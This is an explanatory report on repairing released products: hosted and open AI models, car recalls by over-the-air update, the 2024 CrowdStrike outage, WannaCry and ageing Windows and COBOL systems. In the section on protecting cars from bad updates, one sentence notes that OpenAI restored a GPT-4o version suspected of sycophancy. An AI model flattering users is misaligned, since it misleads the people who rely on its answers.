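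Many people rent open models from a host instead of running them themselves, especially the largest models. The host can add a filter, install a safer version or stop offering the model, and the change reaches all its customers at once. It can also change the model without telling them, as earlier monitoring of hosted open models suggests. Unlike customers of a closed model, these customers can move to another host or download the original weights, if they notice the change and have the money and skills.

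Some protections do not depend on controlling the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes ways to make society more resilient, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can catch dangerous sequences whichever AI model a customer used. For fake images, its examples include detection tools, public education and legal liability for people who make or spread the images. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down websites that let people create fake nude images of women and girls. Such a suit can close a service that thousands of people use, but it cannot remove a copy of the model from someone's own computer. The report acknowledges that there is little concrete evidence yet on how well resilience measures work against AI risks.

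## Over-the-air software recalls of cars

A carmaker must try to find the owner of a dangerous car it has sold, but many owners never get the letter or never bring the car in. An over-the-air update, which the manufacturer sends to the car over a wireless network, avoids both problems. It gives the carmaker some of the control over cars it has already sold that the provider of a hosted model has over its model. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, has no list of the people who have a copy.

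### What counts as a recall

In the United States, a recall is a legal procedure that starts when a manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the manufacturer must file a report that identifies the vehicles, describes the problem and explains the planned free remedy. Within 60 days, it must write to owners by first-class mail, even if the remedy is not ready. It must then report the number of repaired vehicles every quarter for two years and once a year for three more.

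None of these duties depends on how the manufacturer makes the repair. A wireless update that corrects a safety defect is still a recall, and the owner still gets a letter. Over-the-air updates could have avoided the workshop visits in a long series of software recalls, but not the recalls themselves, contrary to what *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) claims.

According to the same survey, manufacturers update electronic control units (small computers that run functions such as the engine) over the air, as well as maps, entertainment apps, the operating system beneath those apps, and the unit that connects the car to the network. Most map errors are a nuisance, but an error in a control unit can be a safety defect. Manufacturers therefore use one channel for both ordinary updates and recalls, and have to decide which one each change is.

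Recalls fixed by remote update have become common. The figures below come from NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) and include those fixed only partly this way. A car with two recalls in a year counts twice.

| Recall year | Vehicles with a remote remedy | Share of all vehicles recalled | Manufacturer with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.96 million | 7% | Mercedes-Benz |
| 2022 | 5.23 million | 17% | Tesla |
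| 2023 | 2.68 million | 8% | Tesla |
| 2024 | 6.79 million | 23% | Tesla |
| 2025 | 4.40 million | 15% | Ford |

The totals fluctuate because a single recall can cover millions of cars. The number of manufacturers using remote remedies is a steadier sign of growth. It rose from five in 2021 to 14 in 2025.

### How many cars get repaired

NHTSA calculates a completion rate by dividing the number of vehicles repaired by the number recalled, excluding those that the manufacturer reports as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach. If a company recalls 1,000 cars, of which 100 have been scrapped, and repairs 630, the completion rate is 630 out of 900, or 70%. Cars that are inspected and found to be sound also count as repaired. NHTSA cannot check the figures independently.

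Of the vehicles that the major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022, 61% were repaired within 15 months of a remedy becoming available. *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a slightly higher rate of 69% for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018, also after 15 months. Both figures cover all recalls, most of which required a visit to a workshop.

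NHTSA does not publish a separate completion rate for remote repairs, but two of its publications allow a rough estimate. The annual report gives the number of vehicles with a remote remedy for each manufacturer, and the *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives the completion rate of individual recalls after eight quarters. For three manufacturers, the remote total for 2023 equals the size of one recall on that list. For the electric carmaker Lucid, the total equals the combined size of three recalls.

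| Manufacturer | Vehicles with a remote remedy, 2023 | Completed after eight quarters |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 60,154 | 95.4% |
| Volvo | 27,457 | 99.5% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 6,422 | 94.3% |
| Lucid (three recalls) | 2,136 | 92.9% to 98.5% |

These rates are much higher than 61%, but the comparison overstates the advantage of remote repair. The manufacturers had eight quarters instead of five, and cars that can receive such updates tend to be new. Owners of new cars visit dealers more often, and NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a usual completion rate of around 87% for cars up to three years old. The rates for remote repair are about 6 to 12 percentage points higher than that. NHTSA also warns against comparing one recall with another, because parts shortages delay some repairs. In any of these recalls, a workshop may have done part of the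 work.

Tesla's recalls show a similar gap. Its five largest on the list, which covered between 29,348 and 1.1 million cars each, had completion rates of 96.5% to 99.7%. Its seven smaller ones had rates of 69.4% to 88.7%. Software fixes for the large recalls and workshop repairs for the small ones could explain the gap, but the list does not include the repair method.

Even a 12-point gain in the repair rate matters in a large recall. The largest of Tesla's five recalls covered 1,096,762 cars, and the repair rate of 99.3% left about 7,700 unrepaired. A rate of 87% would have left more than 140,000.

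### Why owners miss a workshop repair

Recall letters can miss a car's current owner because cars are sold and owners move. In some older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles changed owner or address within a year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with an open recall might not have been getting its letters. In a door-to-door canvassing trial, nearly half of the registration details were wrong. A remote update goes directly to the car, so it doesn't depend on knowing who owns the car or where they live.

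Owners who get the letter may still not act on it. About 40% of those surveyed gave inconvenience as the main reason, and only half of the owners in one survey would travel as far as 10 miles for a repair. Federal law does not require private owners to have their cars fixed, and NHTSA cannot make them do it, though it can pressure the manufacturer and order further notices.

The need for parts is another obstacle to completing recalls. NHTSA found that recalls had a completion rate of about 80% when a remedy was available within 60 days, and about 50% when it took more than a year. *Is Time of the Essence?*, a study of 1,221 recalls, also found that prompt notice of a remedy and a large dealer network raised completion. Remote software repairs need no spare parts or dealers, which makes them especially useful to a young company with few workshops. Engineers still need time to write and test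 the fix, and a car has to be within range of a network to receive it.

Governments can achieve similar results without software by legally compelling repairs. After the recall of Takata air bags, which could explode and throw metal at the people in the car, Australia barred unrepaired vehicles from registration. NHTSA reports that 99.9% of the affected vehicles there were repaired, even though each one needed a mechanic. The United States has mostly relied on persuasion, so its low completion rates partly result from a legal choice. But a ban puts the burden on owners, who may lose the use of their car until a mechanic can repair it.

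### Tesla's Autopilot recall

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of an estimated 2,031,220 vehicles, which Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024) describes as almost all the cars it had sold in the United States. The defect was in Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and controls its speed but requires the driver to supervise it at all times. Tesla conceded in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

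NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since 2021 and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role. According to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023. Tesla filed the recall eight weeks later. The remedy was a multi-part update meant to keep drivers' attention on the road and make it clearer to them when Autopilot was engaged.

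On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of vehicles that had received the update. NHTSA also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. A car could therefore count as repaired while its driver used Autopilot without the additional protection.

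NHTSA staff also tested the update with the camera obscured and found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This is direct evidence that the update did not improve the warnings in that condition, but it does not rule out an improvement when the camera has a clear view.

The 20 crashes justified an inquiry but do not prove that the remedy failed. Two million cars cover a great distance in four months, and some would have crashed even with a good remedy. To find out whether the update helped, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after it, on similar roads.

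NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns without making them part of the recall. The law requires a report, letters to owners and a public count of repairs when a change corrects a safety defect, but outsiders may learn little about a change that the manufacturer treats as an ordinary improvement. Providers of hosted models can also make unannounced updates, but a US carmaker breaks the law if it repairs a safety defect without reporting it.

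### Reaching a car and curing the defect

The completion rate measures only the share of defective cars that received the remedy. The share made safe is the completion rate multiplied by the fraction of the cars that received it in which the remedy works. A hypothetical update that reaches 99% of defective cars but prevents the fault in only 40% of them would make 39.6% of the defective cars safe. A new part fitted in a workshop that reaches only 65% of defective cars but works in 95% of them would make more of them safe, about 62%.

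In May 2025, Volvo recalled 413,151 vehicles over their rear-view camera software. AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* reports that 92.56% had been fixed by December, when a second recall replaced the first and the count went back to zero. It adds that every car needed another visit to a dealer. But NHTSA counts 837,771 Volvo vehicles with a remote remedy that year, slightly more than twice the size of the recall, so both rounds were probably at least partly remote.

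Software can only compensate for hardware defects. AutoSoftToday describes five recalls in three years for a single fire risk in nearly 700,000 vehicles. The first attempts relied on software, and only the fifth added new fuel injectors. NHTSA's records list the fifth recall under Ford and still showed no available remedy in February 2026. Software was probably attractive because Ford could provide it sooner and more cheaply than hundreds of thousands of sets of injectors. A quick partial fix can be useful while the parts are in production, as long as nobody records the defect as fixed.

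When NHTSA looks for recalls that are going badly, it classifies every recall with an over-the-air remedy as high risk, along with recalls of air bags and school buses.

### One error in every driverless car

A robotaxi company runs the same driving software in all its cars, so an error in it affects the whole fleet. NHTSA treats such errors like any other safety defect. Its list of automated driving system recalls from 2022 to 2025 includes the robotaxi developers Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Pony.ai.

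Over-the-air updates can spread two kinds of error. The first is a bad rule programmed by engineers, such as one that makes the car ignore any object below a certain height. Engineers can correct the rule directly and then test the change. The second kind comes from training. A neural network trained on few examples of an unusual vehicle may misjudge that vehicle's path, and engineers can't fix this by correcting a single line of code. They have to collect or simulate more examples, retrain the network, and check that it has not become worse at something else, as language models sometimes do after an update.

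A large fleet also turns a rare situation into a frequent one. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars, and each meets a particular odd road layout once in five years. A human driver might never encounter it twice, but the fleet encounters it 600 times a year, more than once a day, and every car makes the same mistake. If the company takes 30 days to notice the mistake and install a correction, the fleet will have made it about 49 times.

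The number of cars also makes central repair especially valuable. The update stops all 3,000 from making the mistake, but human drivers have to learn separately. A company that owns its fleet can keep each car off the road until it has the update, while a manufacturer that has sold its cars can only advise the owners not to drive them.

A recall of driverless cars means that the company or the regulator found a defect and the law required a public record of it. The recall alone is not evidence that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Judging their safety requires their crash rates before and after the correction, and the rate for human drivers on the same roads.

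### Protecting a car from a bad update

A bad update to a car is in some ways worse than a bad update to a hosted model, because the carmaker has to fix each car separately, and some may be in an underground garage or on a motorway. If the update has disabled the car's network connection, a technician has to come to the car, as people had to repair many computers by hand after the CrowdStrike update of July 2024.

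One way manufacturers can reduce the risk is to sign their software. The manufacturer uses a secret key to produce a signature that matches only one file, and the car checks the signature with a public key before installing anything. If an attacker changes the file, the check fails. But a signature proves only where the software came from. If the manufacturer signs a faulty update, the car will accept it, as SolarWinds' customers accepted genuine updates that contained an attacker's code.

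The car should also install an update only when it is safe to do so. For a control unit that affects steering or braking, the car should be parked, have enough charge to finish the installation, and be unable to drive off until it is done. These conditions prevent an interrupted installation from leaving the car with incomplete software. They do not protect against mistakes in an update that installs correctly, which may appear only later, when the car is moving fast.

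Another protection is to keep the earlier version in the car. A control unit with enough memory runs the old software from one storage area while it writes the new software to another, then restarts with the new version. If the new version fails to start, the unit goes back to the old one without help from the manufacturer. This works well for a program that crashes at once. A driving system that starts normally but brakes for no reason would pass this startup check, so the manufacturer or the driver would have to notice the fault.

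Reversing a recall update also brings back the defect that the update was supposed to remove. If a fix for a braking fault disables the headlights, the manufacturer has to decide which fault is more dangerous while its engineers write a third version, and it may have to tell people not to drive the car. OpenAI had a milder form of this problem in April 2025, when it restored a version of GPT-4o that its staff had already suspected of sycophancy.

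A staged release protects the other cars only if the fault appears in the first ones to get the update. Drivers would notice a blank screen on the first morning, but a fault that occurs only on icy roads would not appear in a summer trial. A manufacturer also has to weigh the benefit of a delay against the danger of the original defect, which remains in each car until it is updated.

US recall rules mainly deal with defects that have already been found. UN Regulation 156 covers how manufacturers manage software updates, so it applies to the process that should stop a bad update before it reaches a car. The two approaches complement each other because a sound process makes faulty updates less likely, and a recall requires the manufacturer to admit to a safety defect and report how many cars it has repaired.

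## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software watches for attacks on the computers of large organisations. On 19 July 2024 it sent Falcon a faulty file that crashed Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing before they could download a corrected one, and someone had to repair each of those by hand.

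Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes still disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines.

### A missing input

CrowdStrike updates the sensor, the part of Falcon that runs on each computer, in two ways. New sensor releases contain program code. Rapid Response Content consists of small data files that specify which behaviour the existing code should look for, and CrowdStrike sometimes sends more than one update a day, according to *Uncertainty in security* (2025).

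The faulty file was Rapid Response Content. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that it contained patterns for detecting the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Each pattern had 21 fields, and the sensor was supposed to supply a value to compare with each one. But the sensor code that CrowdStrike had released in February, with version 7.11, supplied only 20 values.

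The mismatch caused no trouble for nearly five months because every earlier pattern had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing input. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value in that field. The sensor read the memory just after the 20th input, treated the unrelated data there as an address, and tried to read from that address, which was invalid.

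Such an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program. But Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can see and block what other programs do. An error there stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had several chances to find the fault, and missed it each time.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | No step compared the 21 fields with the 20 inputs |
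| Twelve automated test cases | All had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test in March | The test pattern accepted any value |
| Four patterns released in March and April | All had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Windows certification | It covered only the content files that existed at the time |
| Automatic check of the July file | The checking program assumed that the sensor supplied 21 inputs |

CrowdStrike released the July file partly because the four earlier patterns had worked. None of those patterns had used field 21, so their success was no evidence about it. The Stack, a technology news site, criticised the company for relying on the checking program instead of testing the file on real machines.

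### Why so few computers did so much damage

Microsoft says the impact was broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. *Uncertainty in security* says the outage disrupted about 60% of the Fortune 500 and more than 24,000 other customers. Those figures may count all CrowdStrike customers, including those whose computers didn't crash. The paper also gives the wrong month for the outage.

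Some organisations had far more than 1% of their computers crash. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina, recorded 8,647 crashes, equivalent to about 60% of its devices.

The time of day probably mattered too. CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC, which was early afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York. The file did not affect computers that were switched off until CrowdStrike withdrew it. In the United States, that would have spared many office computers but not the machines that hospitals and airlines run all night. The hour did help ECU Health in one way, because few staff were working. Many of the servers that deliver patient records were not in use and did not crash, so the records system stayed up.

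A service can also fail when only some of its computers do. Airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike said the outage hit separate systems for calculating aircraft weight, checking in customers and answering calls, according to *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, a court order of June 2025. A hospital scan similarly depends on the imaging device, the image archive and the patient's record. If each had a one-in-three chance of being down, independently of the others, all three would work for only about 30% of scans (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔), unless staff could find another machine.

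For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned hospitals' internet services from outside and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans.

Some of the 759 hospitals may have had unrelated problems, because the method counted any unusually large drop in responses. But failures of one type of connection, used to exchange patient records, rose from an average of 6 a day to 128 on 19 July, which is hard to explain by chance. The scans could not show whether any patient was harmed, or whether staff had worked around a failed system.

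### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

ECU Health got its first reports of crashes at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike withdrew the file. By then, the file was already on the hospitals' disks. Falcon loads early in Windows startup to catch malicious software that loads before other programs. A computer that restarted therefore loaded the faulty file again and crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of activity on a named pipe.

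A computer could recover without a technician only if it downloaded the corrected file before the next crash. ECU Health told staff to restart their machines twice, and this fixed most of them. That result contradicts Tully and colleagues' statement that the repair required direct access to every affected computer.

The health system had to repair 729 devices by hand. Technicians started them in Safe Mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, then deleted the faulty file and restarted them. If a disk was encrypted, the technician first had to find and enter a recovery key. Some computers had to be started from a USB stick, and when that failed too, staff reinstalled the operating system.

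The 729 devices were about 8% of the recorded crashes. If the same share applied worldwide, people would have had to repair roughly 700,000 computers by hand. The true number could be very different, because one health system is not a representative sample.

ECU Health recovered most of its devices within 24 hours. Among the hospital networks that Tully and colleagues scanned, about 58% of the disruptions ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. Worldwide, more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* treats the 97% as the share of affected computers that had recovered. But CrowdStrike counted all its Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, and compared the total with the week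 before, so the crashed machines probably recovered more slowly.

Recovery also depended on the customer. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United cancelled about 1,500, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). ITPro reports that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers manually. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say Delta turned down their help.

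Other faults have damaged the systems needed to repair them. In October 2021, a configuration error during routine maintenance cut off Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses. Facebook ran these servers itself, on the network that had failed, and *Software is infrastructure* (2025) says their loss made the outage worse. Similarly, the provider of a hosted model can restore an old version only while it can reach its own servers.

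One solution is to let a machine recover without help. Some of ECU Health's servers load a clean master copy every time they start, so a restart fixed them once the corrected file was available. A sensor could also return to its last working content file after two crashes in a row, as a car's control unit can with its old software. The computer would run, but without the newest detection patterns.

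### Customers who had chosen to wait

CrowdStrike released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. After that, customers could choose the latest version or stay one or two versions behind, so a cautious company could let others find the faults first.

This choice did not apply to Rapid Response Content, as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains. The July file went to every online Windows computer with version 7.11 or later, so a company that had deliberately stayed on an older version in that range got the file at the same time as everyone else, and its computers crashed.

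CrowdStrike treated these files differently because they contained data rather than code. But new data can make existing code behave in ways it never has before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had a similar failure in November 2025. Computer Weekly reports that a change made a configuration file larger than expected, and that the file spread across the company's network and caused crashes.

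CrowdStrike has since changed the code and the release process. It corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check that an input exists before reading it. Each new pattern must now pass its own tests. New content goes out in stages, with a waiting period at each one, and customers can decide when and where to install it.

Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published repair scripts. Moving security software out of the kernel would give more lasting protection, because an error in it would not crash Windows. CrowdStrike said in August 2024 that it would use whatever support Windows offered for this, but that significant work remained before security products could run without a kernel driver.

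### Losses and lawsuits

The most widely quoted estimate of the losses is $5.4 billion. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software-checking tool, attributes it to the insurance company Parametrix. Publications disagree about what the figure covers. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) says it includes only Fortune 500 companies and mentions global estimates of up to $10 billion, while *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) applies it to the whole United States. Delta puts its loss at about $500 million, but it is suing CrowdStrike and so has an interest in a high figure.

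Insurance covered some of the damage. United Airlines says that seven of its insurers paid their share of its claim but that an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). United is suing Homesite.

CrowdStrike has won the early rulings in two other groups of cases. In June 2025 Judge Robert Pitman dismissed a suit by airline passengers, finding that the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims. The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld his decision on 20 May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). Curley (2026) reports in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* that a passenger has asked the US Supreme Court to take the case.

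Shareholders accused CrowdStrike of misleading them about its testing, citing former employees who said the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that Pitman dismissed this suit in January 2026, mainly because the shareholders had not adequately alleged an intent to defraud. He let them try to amend their complaint.

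Neither decision settles whether CrowdStrike was careless. Delta's suit could, since a Georgia judge allowed most of it to proceed in May 2025. CrowdStrike has sued Delta in return, and both suits were pending in June 2026. That month the US Transportation Department announced that it had closed its investigation of how Delta treated its passengers and imposed no penalty, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike*.

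### The case for instant updates

CrowdStrike had a good reason to send some files quickly. When attackers start using a new technique, customers' computers can't detect it until they receive an update. A successful attack can also do more damage than a faulty update. Dennis and colleagues cite an average of more than 24 days of disruption, and a cost of $10 million, when an attack forces a hospital to work without its normal systems.

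An invented example shows how to weigh the two risks. Suppose one update in 10,000 is faulty and crashes 8.5 million computers. Releasing every update to all users at once then causes an average of 850 crashes per update. Suppose also that a two-hour trial would catch almost every such fault, but that attackers would break into 400 unprotected computers in the meantime. The trial is worthwhile only if a break-in does less than about twice as much harm as a crash, which is doubtful for something like ransomware. If the trial takes only ten minutes, attackers get into about 33 computers, and it is worthwhile unless a break-in is more than about 25 times as harmful as a crash.

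A short trial on a handful of machines would probably have caught the July 2024 fault, which crashed a computer the next time the sensor received a notification about a named pipe. Speed also mattered less than usual, because CrowdStrike had sent the file to gather information about possible new attack techniques. The case for skipping a trial is much stronger when a file blocks an attack that is already spreading.

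A staged release can still miss a fault in code that hasn't run yet. In 2025 Google Cloud released new code one region at a time and saw no problem, because the faulty part hadn't been activated. A later policy change activated it and caused widespread errors. CrowdStrike's February 2024 sensor release had also gone through a staged rollout. Both companies also needed to stage the data that later activated the code.

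Letting customers delay updates protects them only if someone else installs the updates first. If every customer waits a day, any fault appears a day later, on all their computers at once. CrowdStrike therefore needs its own trial group, however much control it gives customers.

Bad updates may also make people slower to install good ones. *To Patch or Not to Patch* cites a survey in which more than half of the professionals considered badly executed patches a greater risk to stability than a data breach. A company that puts off updates for this reason avoids some crashes but stays open to attacks that its supplier already knows how to stop.

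## Why Windows XP and COBOL systems were hard to retire

Postponed updates had serious consequences for England's National Health Service (NHS) on 12 May 2017, when WannaCry, a program that locks computers and demands a ransom, hit more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), and Microsoft had published a fix for Windows 7 in March. Many people nevertheless blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting three years earlier.

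Microsoft had stopped repairing Windows XP, which was a separate problem from users being unable to stop using it. Microsoft could solve the first problem by releasing a patch, and did so on the day of the attack, but it could not make a hospital replace a scanner that had XP built in.

### Windows XP after the end of support

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 and ended support on 8 April 2014. XP computers kept working, but most no longer got fixes for newly discovered flaws. The research company Net Applications estimated from website visits that XP was on more than a quarter of desktop computers the month before support ended.

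Customers could still pay Microsoft for custom support. The UK government paid about £5.5 million to cover public bodies for a year. In 2014, officials told NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, that this support would end in April 2015 and that they needed "robust plans" to move off XP.

Two years after that deadline, about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still used Windows XP. Some MRI scanners had XP embedded in them, and only the companies that supplied the scanners could update them. NHS bodies told the National Audit Office that these companies' support was often poor. A trust could protect a scanner by disconnecting it from the network, but staff might then have to move the results by hand.

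Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) announced the XP patch and called it a "highly unusual step". Engadget's *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight 'WannaCrypt' attacks* (2017) noted that XP was 16 years old. Microsoft could evidently still repair XP, but had made a business decision to stop doing so for most customers. A company might make that decision because every old version takes staff to maintain and test, and because customers who expect free emergency patches have less reason to upgrade. The patch came too late for computers that WannaCry had already locked, and other owners still had to download and install it.

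### What WannaCry did to the NHS

WannaCry locked staff at 34 of England's 236 trusts out of devices. Another 46 trusts were disrupted without reporting an infection, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution or shared data with an infected trust. The attack also infected 595 GP practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000, including at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, but nobody counted the cancelled GP appointments or the diverted ambulances.

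Most of the NHS devices that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, so replacing every XP machine would have left them just as vulnerable. This doesn't mean that Windows 7 was more dangerous than XP, because more than 90% of all NHS devices ran Windows 7. Comparing the two would require the share of each that WannaCry infected, which the National Audit Office does not give.

On 17 March, eight weeks before the attack, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told trusts to install the Windows 7 patch. It told them again on 28 April, but it could not order them to comply, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

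The supplier had published a patch, but each organisation still had to install it. The provider of a hosted model can skip that step. The NHS began to work more centrally only after the attack, when it told every trust to report by midnight whether it had installed the patch. By Sunday evening, 44% of GP practices had the necessary patches.

A central control in WannaCry itself stopped the attack. The program checked for a particular web address before it locked a computer, and on the Friday evening a security researcher activated that address. WannaCry then stopped locking devices, including unpatched ones. The National Audit Office adds that trusts could have protected themselves by managing their firewalls properly, whichever version of Windows they used.

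### Windows 10 and the price of staying

Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025 but let consumers sign up for extended security updates. They can sync their PC settings to get the extension free, pay $30, or redeem 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*. One licence covers up to ten computers and provides important security updates, but no other fixes or technical help. In the European Economic Area, users only need to sign in with a Microsoft account, according to Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers*.

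Businesses pay more each year. Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, gives prices of $61 per computer for the first year, $122 for the second, and $427 in total over three years. A company with 1,000 old computers would therefore pay $427,000 without replacing any of them.

The rising price of extended security updates gives companies that have put off replacing old computers a reason to do it. It has less effect when a computer runs special equipment that doesn't work with Windows 11. According to ServerNews' *ESU на носу*, Lansweeper, which sells software for tracking computers, thinks most of the remaining machines are tied to hardware, and that replacing that hardware would be more expensive or more difficult than buying the updates.

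The consumer extension of Windows 10 security updates was due to end on 13 October 2026, according to BetaNews' *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates slide into the Microsoft Store*, but Microsoft later moved the date to 12 October 2027. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft extends Windows 10 ESU through October 2027* dates the change to 25 June 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* reports that Microsoft edited a support page without announcing it. The extra year protects people who can't yet leave Windows 10, but it came too late for anyone who had already bought a new computer to meet the old deadline.

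Estimates of how many people still use Windows 10 vary widely.

| Estimate | Date | Windows 10 share | Computers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatCounter | September 2025 | 43.8% | Windows computers that visit certain websites |
| Lansweeper | July 2026 | 16.9% | Windows PCs in the company's data |
| StatCounter | September 2026 | 27.8% | Windows computers that visit certain websites |
| Steam | November 2026 | 20.3% | Computers of people who play games through Steam |

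The StatCounter figures come from CNews' *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11* (2026), the Lansweeper figure from Hale's *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (2026), and the Steam figure from IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) cautions that StatCounter measures web visits, not machines, so a computer that is rarely online hardly counts. StatCounter's figures therefore probably leave out much of the equipment that is hardest to replace.

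Hale wrote that users were finally switching, while CNews, citing the same numbers, wrote that they were refusing to. The old version's share fell by 16 percentage points in a year, which supports Hale, but more than a quarter of Windows users were still on it, and that is a large group to leave behind.

These estimates don't separate the remaining computers that have the extension from those that don't, so the number without protection is unknown. Lansweeper found about three times as many active vulnerabilities on an average Windows 10 device as on a Windows 11 device, though it sells tools for finding such devices. The number of fixes is also growing. Microsoft fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities in its products in November 2026, the third month in a row with around 1,000, and @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026) links this to Microsoft's use of AI to find flaws. Not all of these flaws affect Windows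 10, but a computer without the extension gets no fixes for the ones that do, and attackers can study the published fixes to learn where the flaws are.

### Why COBOL programs stay in use

COBOL is a programming language from 1959, designed for business records such as payrolls, bills and bank accounts. Its instructions resemble English sentences, for example "SUBTRACT WITHDRAWAL FROM BALANCE", and it can store amounts of money as exact decimal numbers. Banks, insurers and governments still run important systems written in it.

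Nobody knows how much COBOL there is. A popular figure of about 800 billion lines comes from a 2022 survey for Micro Focus, which sold COBOL tools. Most of the code belongs to companies that don't publish it, as Dau, Tan and colleagues note in *COBOL-Coder* (2026), so outsiders can't check the total.

COBOL users find their programs hard to replace, but they have not lost their supplier as XP users did. Programmers still maintain compilers for the language, and an organisation that owns a COBOL program can change it whenever it likes.

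| System | Who can still repair it | Why the old system or fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7 in the NHS, May 2017 | Microsoft | Trusts had not installed the patch |
| Windows XP in a scanner | Microsoft for XP, but only the scanner's supplier could install updates | The trust needed the scanner |
| Windows 10 since October 2025 | Microsoft, for users with the extension | Some computers can't run Windows 11 |
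| A bank's COBOL program | The bank, if it has the staff | A replacement may behave differently |

One obstacle is that the program may be the only complete record of the organisation's rules. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a telecommunications system that exempted suspended accounts from a rule. When programmers translated the system into a newer language, the new version compiled without errors but omitted the exemption, which had been in use for 15 years.

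Some behaviour in old programs began as a mistake that people came to depend on. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) calls this "broken-as-usual". Suppose a billing program has always charged a day too little for February, and the accounts department adds the missing day by hand. A new program that gets February right would charge customers twice for that day, because the department would still add it. To replace the old program safely, someone has to find out about the manual correction.

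COBOL programs also exchange data with databases, message queues and other programs, each of which may depend on a particular format or order. Changing one program can therefore break another. The people who know about these connections are retiring, and once they leave, their organisation has to work out the connections from the code.

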